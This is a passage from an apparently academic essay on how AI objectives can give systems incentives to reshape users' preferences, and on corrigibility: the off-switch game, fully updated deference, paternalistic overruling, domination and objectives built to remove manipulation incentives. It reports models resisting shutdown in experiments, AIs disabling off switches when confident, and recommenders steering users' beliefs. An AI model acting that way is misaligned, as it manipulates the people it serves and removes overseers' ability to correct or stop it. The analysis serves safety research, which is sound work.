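| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |
| 5 | 300 | 50 |

No mixture of the two actions scores higher than the better of these two policies. An AI that plans one or two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, and one that plans three or more turns him into a conspiracy theorist. The exact payoff for inaction matters little. If it were 0, the two policies would tie at two steps, and influencing Bob would still score higher from three steps on.

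A defender of real-time reward can reply that if these numbers are correct, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. This reply assumes that his scores at different times can be added up, and that 100 points mean the same to him before and after the change. Both assumptions are controversial. Natural Bob might also object more strongly if he knew how long the influence would last. He could raise his objection from 100 points to 1,000, which would protect him over short horizons. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

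The appendix contains another example, in which influence is harder to defend. A person in her original cognitive state gives inaction 5 points and influence 0. In the influenced state she gives inaction 25 points and influence 20. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15 points. Influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because she scores both actions 20 points higher in the influenced state. A system that maximises real-time reward therefore influences her against her preference.

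The verdict on this depends on what the points measure. If they measure pleasure, a hedonist can say that the system has benefited her, since she feels much better in the influenced state whatever she prefers. If they measure how well the AI's actions satisfy her preferences, it is hard to see how the AI could help her by acting against those preferences throughout. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect her judgment when all her reward functions agree.

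The best policy under natural Bob's reward function is never to show him the conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a believer, while the best policy under influenced Bob's is always to show them, even if he were to stop believing. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no single policy is optimal according to every reward function the person could come to have. In such cases, someone has to choose an objective, U, that turns each possible history into one number. Carroll and colleagues prove that any DR-MDP with a chosen U is equivalent to an ordinary decision process whose states include the history so far. Treating Bob's cognitive state as part of the world's state doesn't remove the need to choose an objective, because someone must still decide which version of Bob's reward function scores each step.

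### Why long horizons favour influence

Bob's case is a single example with chosen numbers, but Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers a class of cases in which a person has two possible cognitive states, θ₀ at the start and θ₁ after influence. Nothing happens by chance, and the AI can move her to θ₁ only by taking a particular action in a state it can reach. She cannot then return to θ₀.

In words, the theorem is that if the AI can earn more per step in the long run from the changed person than from the unchanged one, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. To put it in symbols, let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step from following policy π forever, starting in state s with the person in cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s₁ the state just after the influencing action. The condition is that some policy π and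 some ε greater than 0 satisfy

r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where the maximum runs over all policies π₀ that never influence the person. If this holds, every optimal policy influences her for a sufficiently large H.

The proof works because the AI loses a limited number of points by influencing the person, while the gain keeps growing. Suppose the AI needs k steps to reach the right moment and change the person, and gives up C points in doing so. A long-run average doesn't depend on its first k terms, so those steps don't change the advantage of more than ε per step. Over a long horizon of H steps, the influencing policy is ahead by roughly εH − C points, which is positive once H exceeds C/ε. A finite model has only finitely many deterministic policies that avoid influence, so the influencing policy beats all of them if the horizon is long enough. If the AI gives up 1,000 points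 to change someone and then gains one extra point a day, it is ahead after about three years.

This theorem makes precise the philosophical argument's premise that changing minds is sometimes the most efficient way to raise welfare. The premise holds whenever a changed person is even slightly easier to please on average, the change is permanent and the system gives enough weight to the future. The theorem assumes that people become easier to please, and whether real people do is an empirical question. It doesn't strictly apply to Bob, because he recovers when the AI stops, but the arithmetic in his case is much the same.

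The theorem also assumes that later rewards count as much as immediate ones. Many AI systems discount later rewards, which weakens the incentive to influence people. Suppose each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1, and the process never ends. With the payoffs above, influencing Bob then beats leaving him alone only if γ is greater than 0.55. With a lower γ, the system would leave him alone however long it ran.

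### Clickbait and short horizons

Keeping horizons short can backfire, as an example with clickbait shows. Suppose that a recommender earns 2 points from a trusting user for ordinary news and 3 for clickbait, but that clickbait leaves the user disillusioned, and a disillusioned user gives every later item 1 point. With a horizon of one step, the recommender picks clickbait, since 3 beats 2. A horizon of three steps accounts for the loss of trust: starting with clickbait earns 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, while showing ordinary news throughout earns 6. This doesn't remove the problem altogether, because the best plan is to show news twice and finish with clickbait, which earns 7. The optimal real-time policy in Carroll and colleagues' version also shows clickbait only at the last step. If the recommender makes a new plan at every step and always looks at least two steps ahead, it never picks clickbait,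 because it never reaches a last step.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But they give a hypothetical in which a recommender that looks further ahead might also learn to make people addicted, a strategy that takes many steps and so would not emerge over a horizon of one or two. They say it remains an open question whether real recommenders find such strategies.

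A given kind of influence can be optimal only for a middle range of horizons. In one of their constructed cases, doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on as its benefits wear off. With a horizon of one step, the AI can't yet change the person. With two to five steps it can, but influence scores worse than doing nothing. Influence scores better from six steps to fifteen, and worse again from sixteen on. In another example, influence is optimal for every odd horizon and suboptimal for every even one. They don't expect such cases in practice, but the examples rule out a general theorem that influence always becomes more attractive, or always less so, as horizons grow.

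It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2016 description of YouTube's recommender, which chose one video at a time based on its predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session. The system looks short-sighted because it compares only single recommendations, but if the company regularly retrains the predictor on data from the latest version, each round improves the policy for the whole session. If the predictions are accurate enough, the policy converges on what a long-horizon planner would do. Real platforms are messier, because their users change and other software filters and reorders the results, but the horizon that matters may still be the period the metric covers.

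### Eight ways to decide whose evaluation counts

Since no choice of horizon removes every influence incentive, Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidate objectives. In the table, r(θ, t) is the score the person would give step t if she were in cognitive state θ. Her actual cognitive state is θ(0) at the start, θ(t) at step t and θ(H) at the end. Sums run over all H steps, and when outcomes are random the system maximises the expected value. V(θ, π) is the expected total of r(θ, t) under policy π, with every step scored from the same state θ.

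| Objective | What the system looks for | Intuition | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Largest Σ r(θ(t), t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Converts Bob once the horizon reaches three steps |
| Final reward | Largest Σ r(θ(H), t) | People judge best in hindsight | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | Largest Σ r(θ(0), t) | A system has no reason to create preferences that don't count | Entrenches what the person wanted at the start, and may change her anyway |
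| Natural shifts reward | Largest Σ Σ p(θ, t) r(θ, t), where p(θ, t) is the chance that she would be in θ at step t under inaction, and the second sum runs over all θ | People should be judged by the standards they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people develop further, and still picks clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Largest Σ r(θ(t), t) among policies under which her cognitive states develop as under inaction | Real-time reward is harmless if influence is impossible | Often permits nothing except inaction |
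| Myopic reward | Largest r(θ(t), t) at each step, ignoring later steps | A system can't exploit a future it ignores | Picks clickbait, and is less useful for anything that requires planning |
| Privileged reward | Largest Σ r(φ, t) for one chosen cognitive state φ | One point of view is the correct one | Someone has to choose φ, and the system may still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | A policy π with V(θ, π) ≥ V(θ, inaction) for every θ, which no other such policy beats for one θ without doing worse for another | The AI should act only if no version of the person would rather it had done nothing | Often permits nothing except inaction |

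The result depends heavily on which of Bob's selves does the scoring. Over five steps, converting Bob earns 300 points if he scores each step as it happens, −500 if his initial self scores every step, and 500 if his final self does. Leaving him alone earns 50 in all three cases. Final reward is the most dangerous of the three because influencing Bob loses no points at the start. Once converted, he gives even the first conspiracy theory 100 points in retrospect, so a single step is enough to make the conversion worthwhile.

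Carroll and colleagues match these objectives to existing ways of training AI. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning resemble real-time reward, since people click according to how they feel at that moment. Methods that infer what people want from demonstrations resemble initial reward, if giving demonstrations doesn't change people. Language models trained on raters' choices can fit two of the eight objectives, depending on what counts as a step. If each token (a word or piece of a word) is a step, the rater scores the whole response after it has affected her, as in final reward. If each response is one step, the training resembles myopic reward.

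These matches are loose and assume, among other things, that the system can tell which cognitive state a person is in and that different people change in the same way. Carroll and colleagues say that the token-by-token reading somewhat stretches the idea of preference change. If the assumptions fail, they expect the learned reward to be a mixture of many people's cognitive states, and maximising that mixture amounts to optimising a privileged reward that nobody chose on purpose. This is no more reassuring, but it means that one can't predict a commercial chatbot's behaviour directly from a row of the table. *Constructive Alignment* gives a similar account of which preferences each method favours and concludes that alignment is underdetermined until one decides which preferences should count.

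### Initial reward and the reluctant poet

Initial reward corresponds to the most promising repair for desire theories, which is to count only the desires a person had before the AI acted. One might expect a system that optimises initial reward to leave people's desires alone.

Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's to show how maximising initial reward can go wrong. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life. An assistant that maximises initial reward scores every step by Derek's original ambition, so it encourages him to start writing, counts each step he spends as a poet as a success, and keeps encouraging him for as long as the process lasts. By his own evaluation at the time, each of those steps is worth −10, so after twenty of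 them he has accumulated −200 points of real-time reward.

Derek's dislike of poetry is a by-product of giving him what he originally wanted, but there is still an influence incentive because the best policy produces that dislike. The assistant would behave the same way if the −10 were −1,000, so nothing in the model limits how unhappy he could become. Natural shifts reward fails here too. Derek would have gone on dreaming about poetry without the assistant, so the evaluations he would have had anyway also favour pushing him into poetry.

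Optimising initial reward can also prevent changes that ought to happen, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy by this measure is to keep feeding him conspiracy theories. If he happens to lose interest, the system draws him back in. Retraining it every month may not help, because the system will have kept him a believer and he will report each month that he wants more.

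A milder example comes from a cooking game in which a player and a robot score points by filling pots with onions and delivering finished soups. At first the player cares only about delivering soups, but she comes to enjoy whichever task she does more of. A robot that maximises initial reward has reason to stop her from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when it would raise their score, because she might come to enjoy it. A robot that maximises real-time reward has reason to make her like handling onions, because each soup takes three onions and she would have more to enjoy. It can do this by blocking her way to the plates she needs for deliveries.

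### Acting only when no version of the person objects

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability". It permits influence if every version of the person finds the resulting policy at least as good as inaction. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI can talk Taylor into either career. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up with, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that remaining undecided is the worst outcome, so the AI may push Taylor toward either one. ParetoUD thus avoids a weakness of real-time reward, which requires comparing the size of one self's gain with another's loss.

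The rule resembles Richard Pettigrew's 2022 condition that a person should judge a nudge to be beneficial both before and after it. If only the later judgment counted, any nudge that changed people enough to make them grateful for it would pass.

Under this rule, a single dissenting self can veto everything. Natural Bob gives −100 to every conspiracy theory and 10 to every step without one, so no amount of influence passes his test, and the AI does nothing. That seems right for Bob, but the payoffs are the same for Diana, the tired woman in the personal-trainer example, so the trainer has to leave her on the couch. The selves with a veto also include every cognitive state the AI could bring about, even those it never would. An AI that became capable of turning Diana into someone who hated all exercise would have to satisfy that person too, so greater skill at influencing people would tend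 to make the rule stricter. This may be a safe way to fail, but it limits how useful a capable assistant could be.

### What the model leaves out

In the formal sense, a good teacher influences people just as a propagandist does, because both leave someone with evaluations she would not otherwise have had. An objective creates an influence incentive if teaching or propaganda is the best policy under it. Proving that an objective creates this incentive is therefore only part of a case against it, which also needs a reason to think the influence would be bad.

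The mathematics can't supply that reason, because Bob's and Diana's payoffs are identical. If an AI ought to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, any rule based only on the payoffs and transitions gets at least one of them wrong. One could object that the payoffs must be incomplete, and that a full account of what Bob and Diana care about would distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues grant that the result depends partly on what the model leaves out, but they doubt that developers could collect everything relevant from people in the form of rewards. The examples alone don't settle this, since their payoffs were chosen to be identical. They do show that a general formula for aggregating a person's scores over time can't replace a judgment about which changes are legitimate.

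It is also not always clear what counts as an AI doing nothing. A personal trainer app can stay silent, but a recommender has to show its users something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inaction policy because a feed ranked by upvotes would probably show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. With clickbait as the baseline, the recommender would count as influencing users when it showed them news. The problem would be worse for widely used assistants, since it is hard to say what people's preferences would have been without them.

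The model also assumes that the designer knows every reward function a person could have and how the person moves between them. Carroll and colleagues think this strengthens their conclusion, because Bob's selves would still disagree even if the designer had perfect information. They seem right about the choice of objective, but the assumption doesn't strengthen predictions about real systems, which have to learn how people change from limited data and may miss opportunities for influence that exist in the model. The examples are meant only to prove that each objective can fail, and they contain no data from real people.

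People also have preferences about how they change, but the model can represent these only indirectly, through the scores those people give to the AI's actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the model might capture autonomy better if reward functions could also score the transitions from one reward function to another. Diana could then welcome being encouraged to exercise but object to being shamed into it, even if both left her equally energetic.

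Like the DR-MDP model, *Constructive Alignment* emphasises that preferences change and that an AI's actions may influence them. It treats this influence as unavoidable and not bad in itself. But it criticises the model for lacking the layered account of values found in research on AI and its social setting. It aims to govern influence in practice and offers no theoretical guarantee of neutrality.

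Only the AI makes choices in the model. The transition probabilities have to account for anything Bob might do for himself, such as closing the app, and in his example they include no such option. Suppose there is some chance that the first conspiracy theory annoys him so much that he leaves for good, after which the AI receives no reward. Over three steps, influencing Bob then increases the AI's expected reward only if that chance is below 35 per cent, but over five steps it still does so at 60 per cent.

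## When a welfare optimiser would defer to people and when it would take control

Alice's assistant could also cancel her fast-food orders or lock her payment card at lunchtime without changing what she wants. Because her evaluations stay the same, an objective can favour this policy without creating an influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' sense. Control and preference shaping are partly substitutes, since a system that can block the order has less need to talk Alice out of it. A designer who forbids only persuasion therefore makes blocking more attractive.

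### Why power over people is useful

The usual argument that an AI would seek power is that money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a system that chooses actions to advance a goal will tend to seek them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) quotes Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that can't finish its task once it is switched off has a reason to avoid its off switch, even if it has no survival instinct.

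Alice's choices to order a burger, vote for a harmful health policy or switch the assistant off can all lower a welfare optimiser's score in the same way. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's ability to override a system as an obstacle to almost any goal the system might have. It makes an exception for a system that has good reason to be uncertain about its objective and correctly models people as the source of that objective.

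Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out a gap in the argument. The power that helps with almost any goal is power to do things, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing any. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich while other people become healthier. Power over people is different, because one party's gain is another's loss. Bales says an AI might still want it, to direct human labour and to stop people from interfering. But these reasons lead to severe disempowerment only if the AI's goals cover long periods and large scales, and force serves it better than trade. The AI must also be strong enough to dominate people, but not so strong that it has nothing to gain from their work or fear from their resistance.

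Bales assumes that the AI's goals include no concern for human flourishing. That assumption is false for a welfare optimiser, which changes the conditions under which it would defer to people or take control. Its goal, the welfare of everyone from now on, is about as broad as a goal can be. A very strong AI of the kind Bales describes might leave people alone, but a welfare optimiser can't ignore them, since their lives determine its score. It has reason to prevent what Bales calls incapacitation, the loss of people's ability to feed themselves, make friends and build a life. It has much less reason to prevent what Bales calls disenfranchisement, the loss of their say over how civilisation develops, unless having that say is part of their welfare.

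Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that even the step to self-preservation needs more support. Staying switched on may help with one of a system's goals but hinder others, which could include respecting people's preferences. The argument therefore depends on everything the system values and how much weight it gives each thing. Thorstad is concerned with human extinction, and most conceptions of welfare give a system strong reasons against that. His point is less reassuring about Alice's lunch, because overruling her would reduce welfare only a little and might increase it. Her protection therefore depends on whether the system values her wishes separately from her welfare.

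Shutdown experiments don't settle whether a welfare optimiser would defer to people. Thorstad reviews one by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When a user prompt told the models to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3, 0 for GPT-5 and 72 for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. The models were finishing an assigned task and nobody's welfare was at stake, so the results are better evidence about the effects of unclear instructions than about systems that care for people.

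### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether an AI could have a reason not to disable its off switch. In their model, a robot that aims to maximise a human's utility is considering an action worth U to that human, but it does not know U. It can act without asking, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

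Suppose Alice's assistant is considering closing her takeaway accounts. It assigns a probability of 0.6 that closing them is worth +10 to her, because she would eat better, and 0.4 that it is worth −20, because ordering in is how she sees her friends.

| Option | Value while the assistant is unsure | Value once it is sure of +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −2 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
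| Defer to a faultless judge | 6 | 10 |
| Defer to a judge who errs one time in five | 3.2 | 8 |

Acting without asking yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If Alice never errs, she approves the action only when it is good for her, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she errs one time in five, she approves a good action with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. Deferring is then still the best option, yielding 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2.

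Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human chooses rationally, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This holds even for a very confident robot. But the human's decision has to depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would do at least as well by choosing for itself between acting and shutting down.

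Russell made this idea the basis of a wider proposal for AI design. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists its three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and it ultimately learns about them from human behaviour. Researchers call this setup cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or an assistance game.

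The assistant has less reason to defer when people make mistakes. With Alice's error rate of one in five, it does nothing if it thinks the probability that the action is good is below one third, defers if the probability is between one third and eight ninths, and acts without asking if it is higher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. They say that if a self-driving car were taking a toddler to preschool alone, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

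They also derive a formula for the trade-off when the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action worth U go ahead, π′(U) is the rate at which that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she reverses the robot's best guess. The second term is what her corrections would cost if they came at random. The first measures how much they tell the robot, which depends on how uncertain it was and how closely her decisions follow U.

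A robot with no idea what people want can't choose useful actions to propose, so designers shouldn't make it as uncertain as possible. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

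Later papers relaxed other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice then depends on five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human can see everything relevant. It proves that an AI may then have an incentive to disable its switch even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, Alice might reasonably reject a plan because she hasn't seen a test result that the assistant has. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee that such a system shuts down when it should. Two of them are that people never request an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows whatever they have observed. A capable welfare optimiser would often know things that people don't, so the case with private information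 seems more realistic.

### Deference that fades as the AI learns

The right-hand column of the table shows what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain AI defers because people know something it doesn't. If it can learn the same thing in another way, it may do better to stay switched on, gather the evidence and then act on its own conclusion. In the example, suppose the assistant could disable its switch, study Alice until it knew the answer, and act only if the answer was +10. This would be worth 6, compared with 3.2 for deferring to her fallible judgment, so it would be the better plan if studying her reduced that value by less than 2.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model, in which the human's decision is the only source of information.

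An AI that is uncertain about its goal may not defer to people, even before it has learned anything. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that is unsure whether it should make paperclips or staples. Averaged over both possibilities, a universe filled half with each probably scores higher than anything people would plausibly do. Similarly, an AI unsure whether welfare is pleasure or satisfied desires might arrange plenty of both and expect this to be better than what people choose for themselves. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Scott Alexander imagines an AI that is uncertain only about which colour humans prefer, and plans to fill the universe with paperclips of that colour.

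*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming error can have this effect. In its simplest example, a plan is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The programmers have a 10 per cent chance of making a sign error that leads the AI to score the −50 outcome as +54. In the 5 per cent of cases where the error and the bad outcome coincide, the AI carries out the plan and ignores any instruction to shut down. This lowers the expected value by 2.5, more than the other cases can make up. The AI is certain that the plan is good, so the human's objection can't change its estimate. The theorem about deference assumes that the AI's prior beliefs and its model of people are correct, but people would most need an off switch when those beliefs or that model are wrong.

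*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a bug. In its example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and estimates that the value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, while asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. Rob stops deferring if there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that her answer is misleading, for instance because she is deceiving herself about what she wants. At 2 per cent, Rob would still be willing to hear her answer, but would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth adds that some AI systems might avoid asking at all, because under certain decision rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, it can be rational to avoid information that might mislead.

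Defenders of Russell's approach can reply that an AI should defer less when it really knows better. If the assistant is right that closing the accounts is worth +10 to Alice, she loses 2 points on average by having a veto. This is a good reply if the AI's beliefs are correct, but Alice can't easily tell such an AI from Carey's, since both are confident and ignore her objection. She might reasonably accept the loss of 2 points to protect herself in case her assistant is the faulty one.

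Thorstad instead replies that an urgent request to shut down is itself evidence that something is badly wrong, so an AI that takes it seriously will often conclude that stopping is best. He adds that an AI may also care about respecting people's wishes as such, and would then rank obeying a request above ignoring it even if both led to the same outcome. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The first argument doesn't help with an AI that is wrongly certain. The second does, but it treats respect for people's wishes as a separate goal and so no longer derives deference from uncertainty about welfare.

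Some researchers therefore build deference in directly. Carey wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is wrong. He also shows that hard-coding obedience isn't enough if the AI can avoid the situations where the shutdown button works. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks safety goals such as deference above the task, so no gain on the task can outweigh them.

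### Paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others, and that his own good is not a sufficient reason. His reasons included that people usually understand their own circumstances and interests better than outsiders do, and that choosing their own way of life is valuable even if they sometimes choose badly.

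In the off-switch game, the first argument is a claim about error rates. It is strong against a Victorian magistrate, but it may be false of an AI that has read Alice's medical records and predicts her regrets better than she can. The second argument applies in the game only if the payoffs count being overruled as a loss. Even then, a large enough gain outweighs that loss, as it does on a list theory that counts autonomy as one part of welfare.

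Mill made an exception for children. He also thought that one may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the man knows about the danger and still wants to cross, one should normally do no more than warn him. Later philosophers distinguished soft paternalism, which overrides choices that are uninformed or not fully voluntary, from hard paternalism, which overrides informed and voluntary choices and is much harder to justify.

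The toddler in the car fits Mill's exception for children. That exception depends on whether someone is competent enough to run her own life, not on whether someone else could run it better. For example, a cardiologist knows more about Alice's heart than she does but still needs her consent to operate. The off-switch game instead compares the human's reliability with the AI's confidence, so a competent adult could be treated like the toddler simply because the AI had become very confident.

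In "Paternalism" (1972), Gerald Dworkin defended some interference on the grounds that rational people would agree to it in advance, as insurance against their own weakness. Odysseus agreed to such interference when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Alice's original instruction to refuse her requests for unhealthy food is similar. Dworkin also placed a heavy burden of proof on the authorities and required them to choose the least restrictive method that would work.

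An expected-value calculation imposes no such burden. The assistant's threshold for overruling Alice was as high as eight ninths only because a mistake would have lost her 20 points. If a mistake would lose her only 1 point, the assistant would act without asking as soon as its probability of being right exceeded 29 per cent, so it could overrule her even when it was probably wrong.

### Domination without interference

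Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people could lose their freedom even if the AI never overruled them. He draws on Philip Pettit's republican theory, which says that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to consider people's interests as those people see them. For example, a pet with a kind owner may be free to roam the house, but only for as long as the owner allows it.

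If Sparrow is right, even a fully successful off-switch game leaves Alice dominated. The assistant defers to her because deferring scores 6 and acting scores −2. It could disable the switch at any time, and only its own estimate of the payoffs prevents it from doing so.

Sparrow considers whether an AI could act as an executive that carries out what people decide after discussion. He replies that citizens are free under a government only if they can contest its decisions and ultimately overthrow it, whereas writers on superintelligence generally assume that such an AI could defeat any attempt to limit its power. He also considers an AI that would never want to harm anyone. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits but maintains that people would still be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it were unable to act against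 their interests. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence, and making its motives permanent would also make any mistakes in them permanent.

A republican critic can reply that this standard is too strict, because a democracy's army could also seize power. Republicans don't usually conclude that a democracy's citizens are slaves, because courts, voters and other soldiers could stop the army. If imperfect checks like these are enough, the test for an AI is whether anything outside it could stop it. Bales notes that a group of AI systems could develop institutions that limit their members' power over people, perhaps because some of them respect human flourishing. I find this reply convincing for a world with many systems of similar strength, as long as they don't all cooperate against people. It doesn't work for a single system far more powerful than everyone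 else, which is the case Sparrow has in mind.

One could also accept the loss of freedom for the benefits. Sparrow allows that people might sometimes be wise to become an AI's pets, though he thinks they should see the prospect as a threat. Others may deny that benevolent power is domination. Bales discusses a view, drawn from the philosopher Amy Allen, that power over someone is not domination if the holder uses it for her benefit. Allen's example is a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. But the coach has the players' consent, and they can leave the team. People living under a welfare optimiser that had disabled its off switch might have no way out, even if it used its power for their benefit.

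## Objectives designed to remove the incentive

An AI scored on people's satisfaction can raise its score by changing people so that they are easier to satisfy. Researchers have proposed objectives under which the AI would gain nothing by doing this, or could do it only up to a limit. Several of these proposals change which effects of an action count towards the score, so a picture of how an action leads to a score makes them easier to follow.

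### Paths from an action to a score

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used diagrams of nodes and arrows to work out which parts of its surroundings an AI has reason to observe and which it has reason to control. Decision nodes stand for what the AI chooses, utility nodes for what its designers score, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second, and an arrow into a decision node shows what the AI knows when it chooses.

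*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a recommender that chooses between political and apolitical posts. The posts affect how much a user clicks along two paths, one direct and one through her opinions. The designers want the system to use the direct path by showing her things that interest her. They don't want it to change her opinions by feeding her polarising content until she clicks more predictably.

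Suppose that the user would click as follows in a week (the numbers are invented).

| Feed | Clicks if she had the opinions an apolitical feed leaves her with | Clicks with the opinions this feed gives her |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | 5 | 5 |
| Political | 4 | 7 |

A system that maximises clicks picks the political feed, because 7 is more than 5. To find out whether her opinions are part of the reason, keep the political feed but give her the opinions she would have had with the apolitical one. Her clicks fall from 7 to 4, so the system has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive on her opinions. In symbols, there is such an incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

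E[U(X_a)] ≠ E[U],

where U is total utility and U(X_a) is the utility when X takes the value it would have had under a different action a, while everything else stays the same.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. The path doesn't guarantee the incentive. If the political feed earned 4 clicks in both columns, for example, the path would still be there but there would be no incentive.

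The definition covers only values of X that the AI's own actions could produce. According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an earlier definition was based on what the AI would gain if it could set X to any value, so it included events the AI could never bring about. Under that definition, a recommender whose users click more on rainy days would have an incentive to control the weather.

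### Ignoring reward that passes through the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training the system as if its actions could not earn reward by changing the person. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Someone's political beliefs are an example, since it may be unethical for designers to rank them. The designers pick a default action, and the system scores each possible action as though the delicate part had developed as it would have under that default.

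With the apolitical feed as the default, the political feed scores 4 and the apolitical feed 5, so the system picks the apolitical one. Hardening the user's opinions does not raise its score, because the calculation does not use the hardened opinions. An assistant trained this way would also get no credit for the contentment it produced by soothing Alice. This objective resembles the natural shifts reward in Carroll and colleagues' comparison of eight objectives, which applies the standards people would have developed without the AI.

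Changing the 4 in the table to a 6 gives a counterexample. The user now prefers political posts from the start (6 against 5), so the system shows them to her, and her opinions harden as before. The system no longer has an instrumental control incentive, but every best policy changes her, so it still has an influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' broader sense. The system bases its next decision on her hardened opinions, so side effects can build up from week to week.

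Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that side effects are possible. Their method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily when someone presses the right spots but stays shut even when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are influenced in many directions. Beliefs seem less likely to be stable in someone who gets most of her news and conversation from a single assistant. How to prove stability is an open problem, though one example of ordinary behaviour with bad results is enough to disprove it.

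The method is also hard to apply to long interactions. Nobody can observe how a user would respond to a month of political posts if those posts hadn't changed her opinions. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify the quantities the method needs, except for effects over a single time step. Developers would have to calculate them from a causal model of how people change, and an error in that model would bring back some of the incentive.

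Finally, the objective does not discourage control. If an assistant locks Alice's payment card at lunchtime, it does not change what she wants, so it gets full credit for her healthier lunch.

### Learning what people want without affecting the answer

Many AI systems have to learn what people want while already acting on their best guess. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), by Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, studies the risk that such an AI will steer the human feedback it learns from towards goals on which it can easily score well.

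Suppose an AI assistant thinks Alice is equally likely to prefer swimming or running, and plans to ask her which. It expects to earn 10 points by helping a swimmer and 5 by helping a runner. If it can make her more likely to say "swim" by showing her photographs of swimming pools before it asks, the learning process is riggable. A process is unriggable if the AI can't push it towards the goal it prefers.

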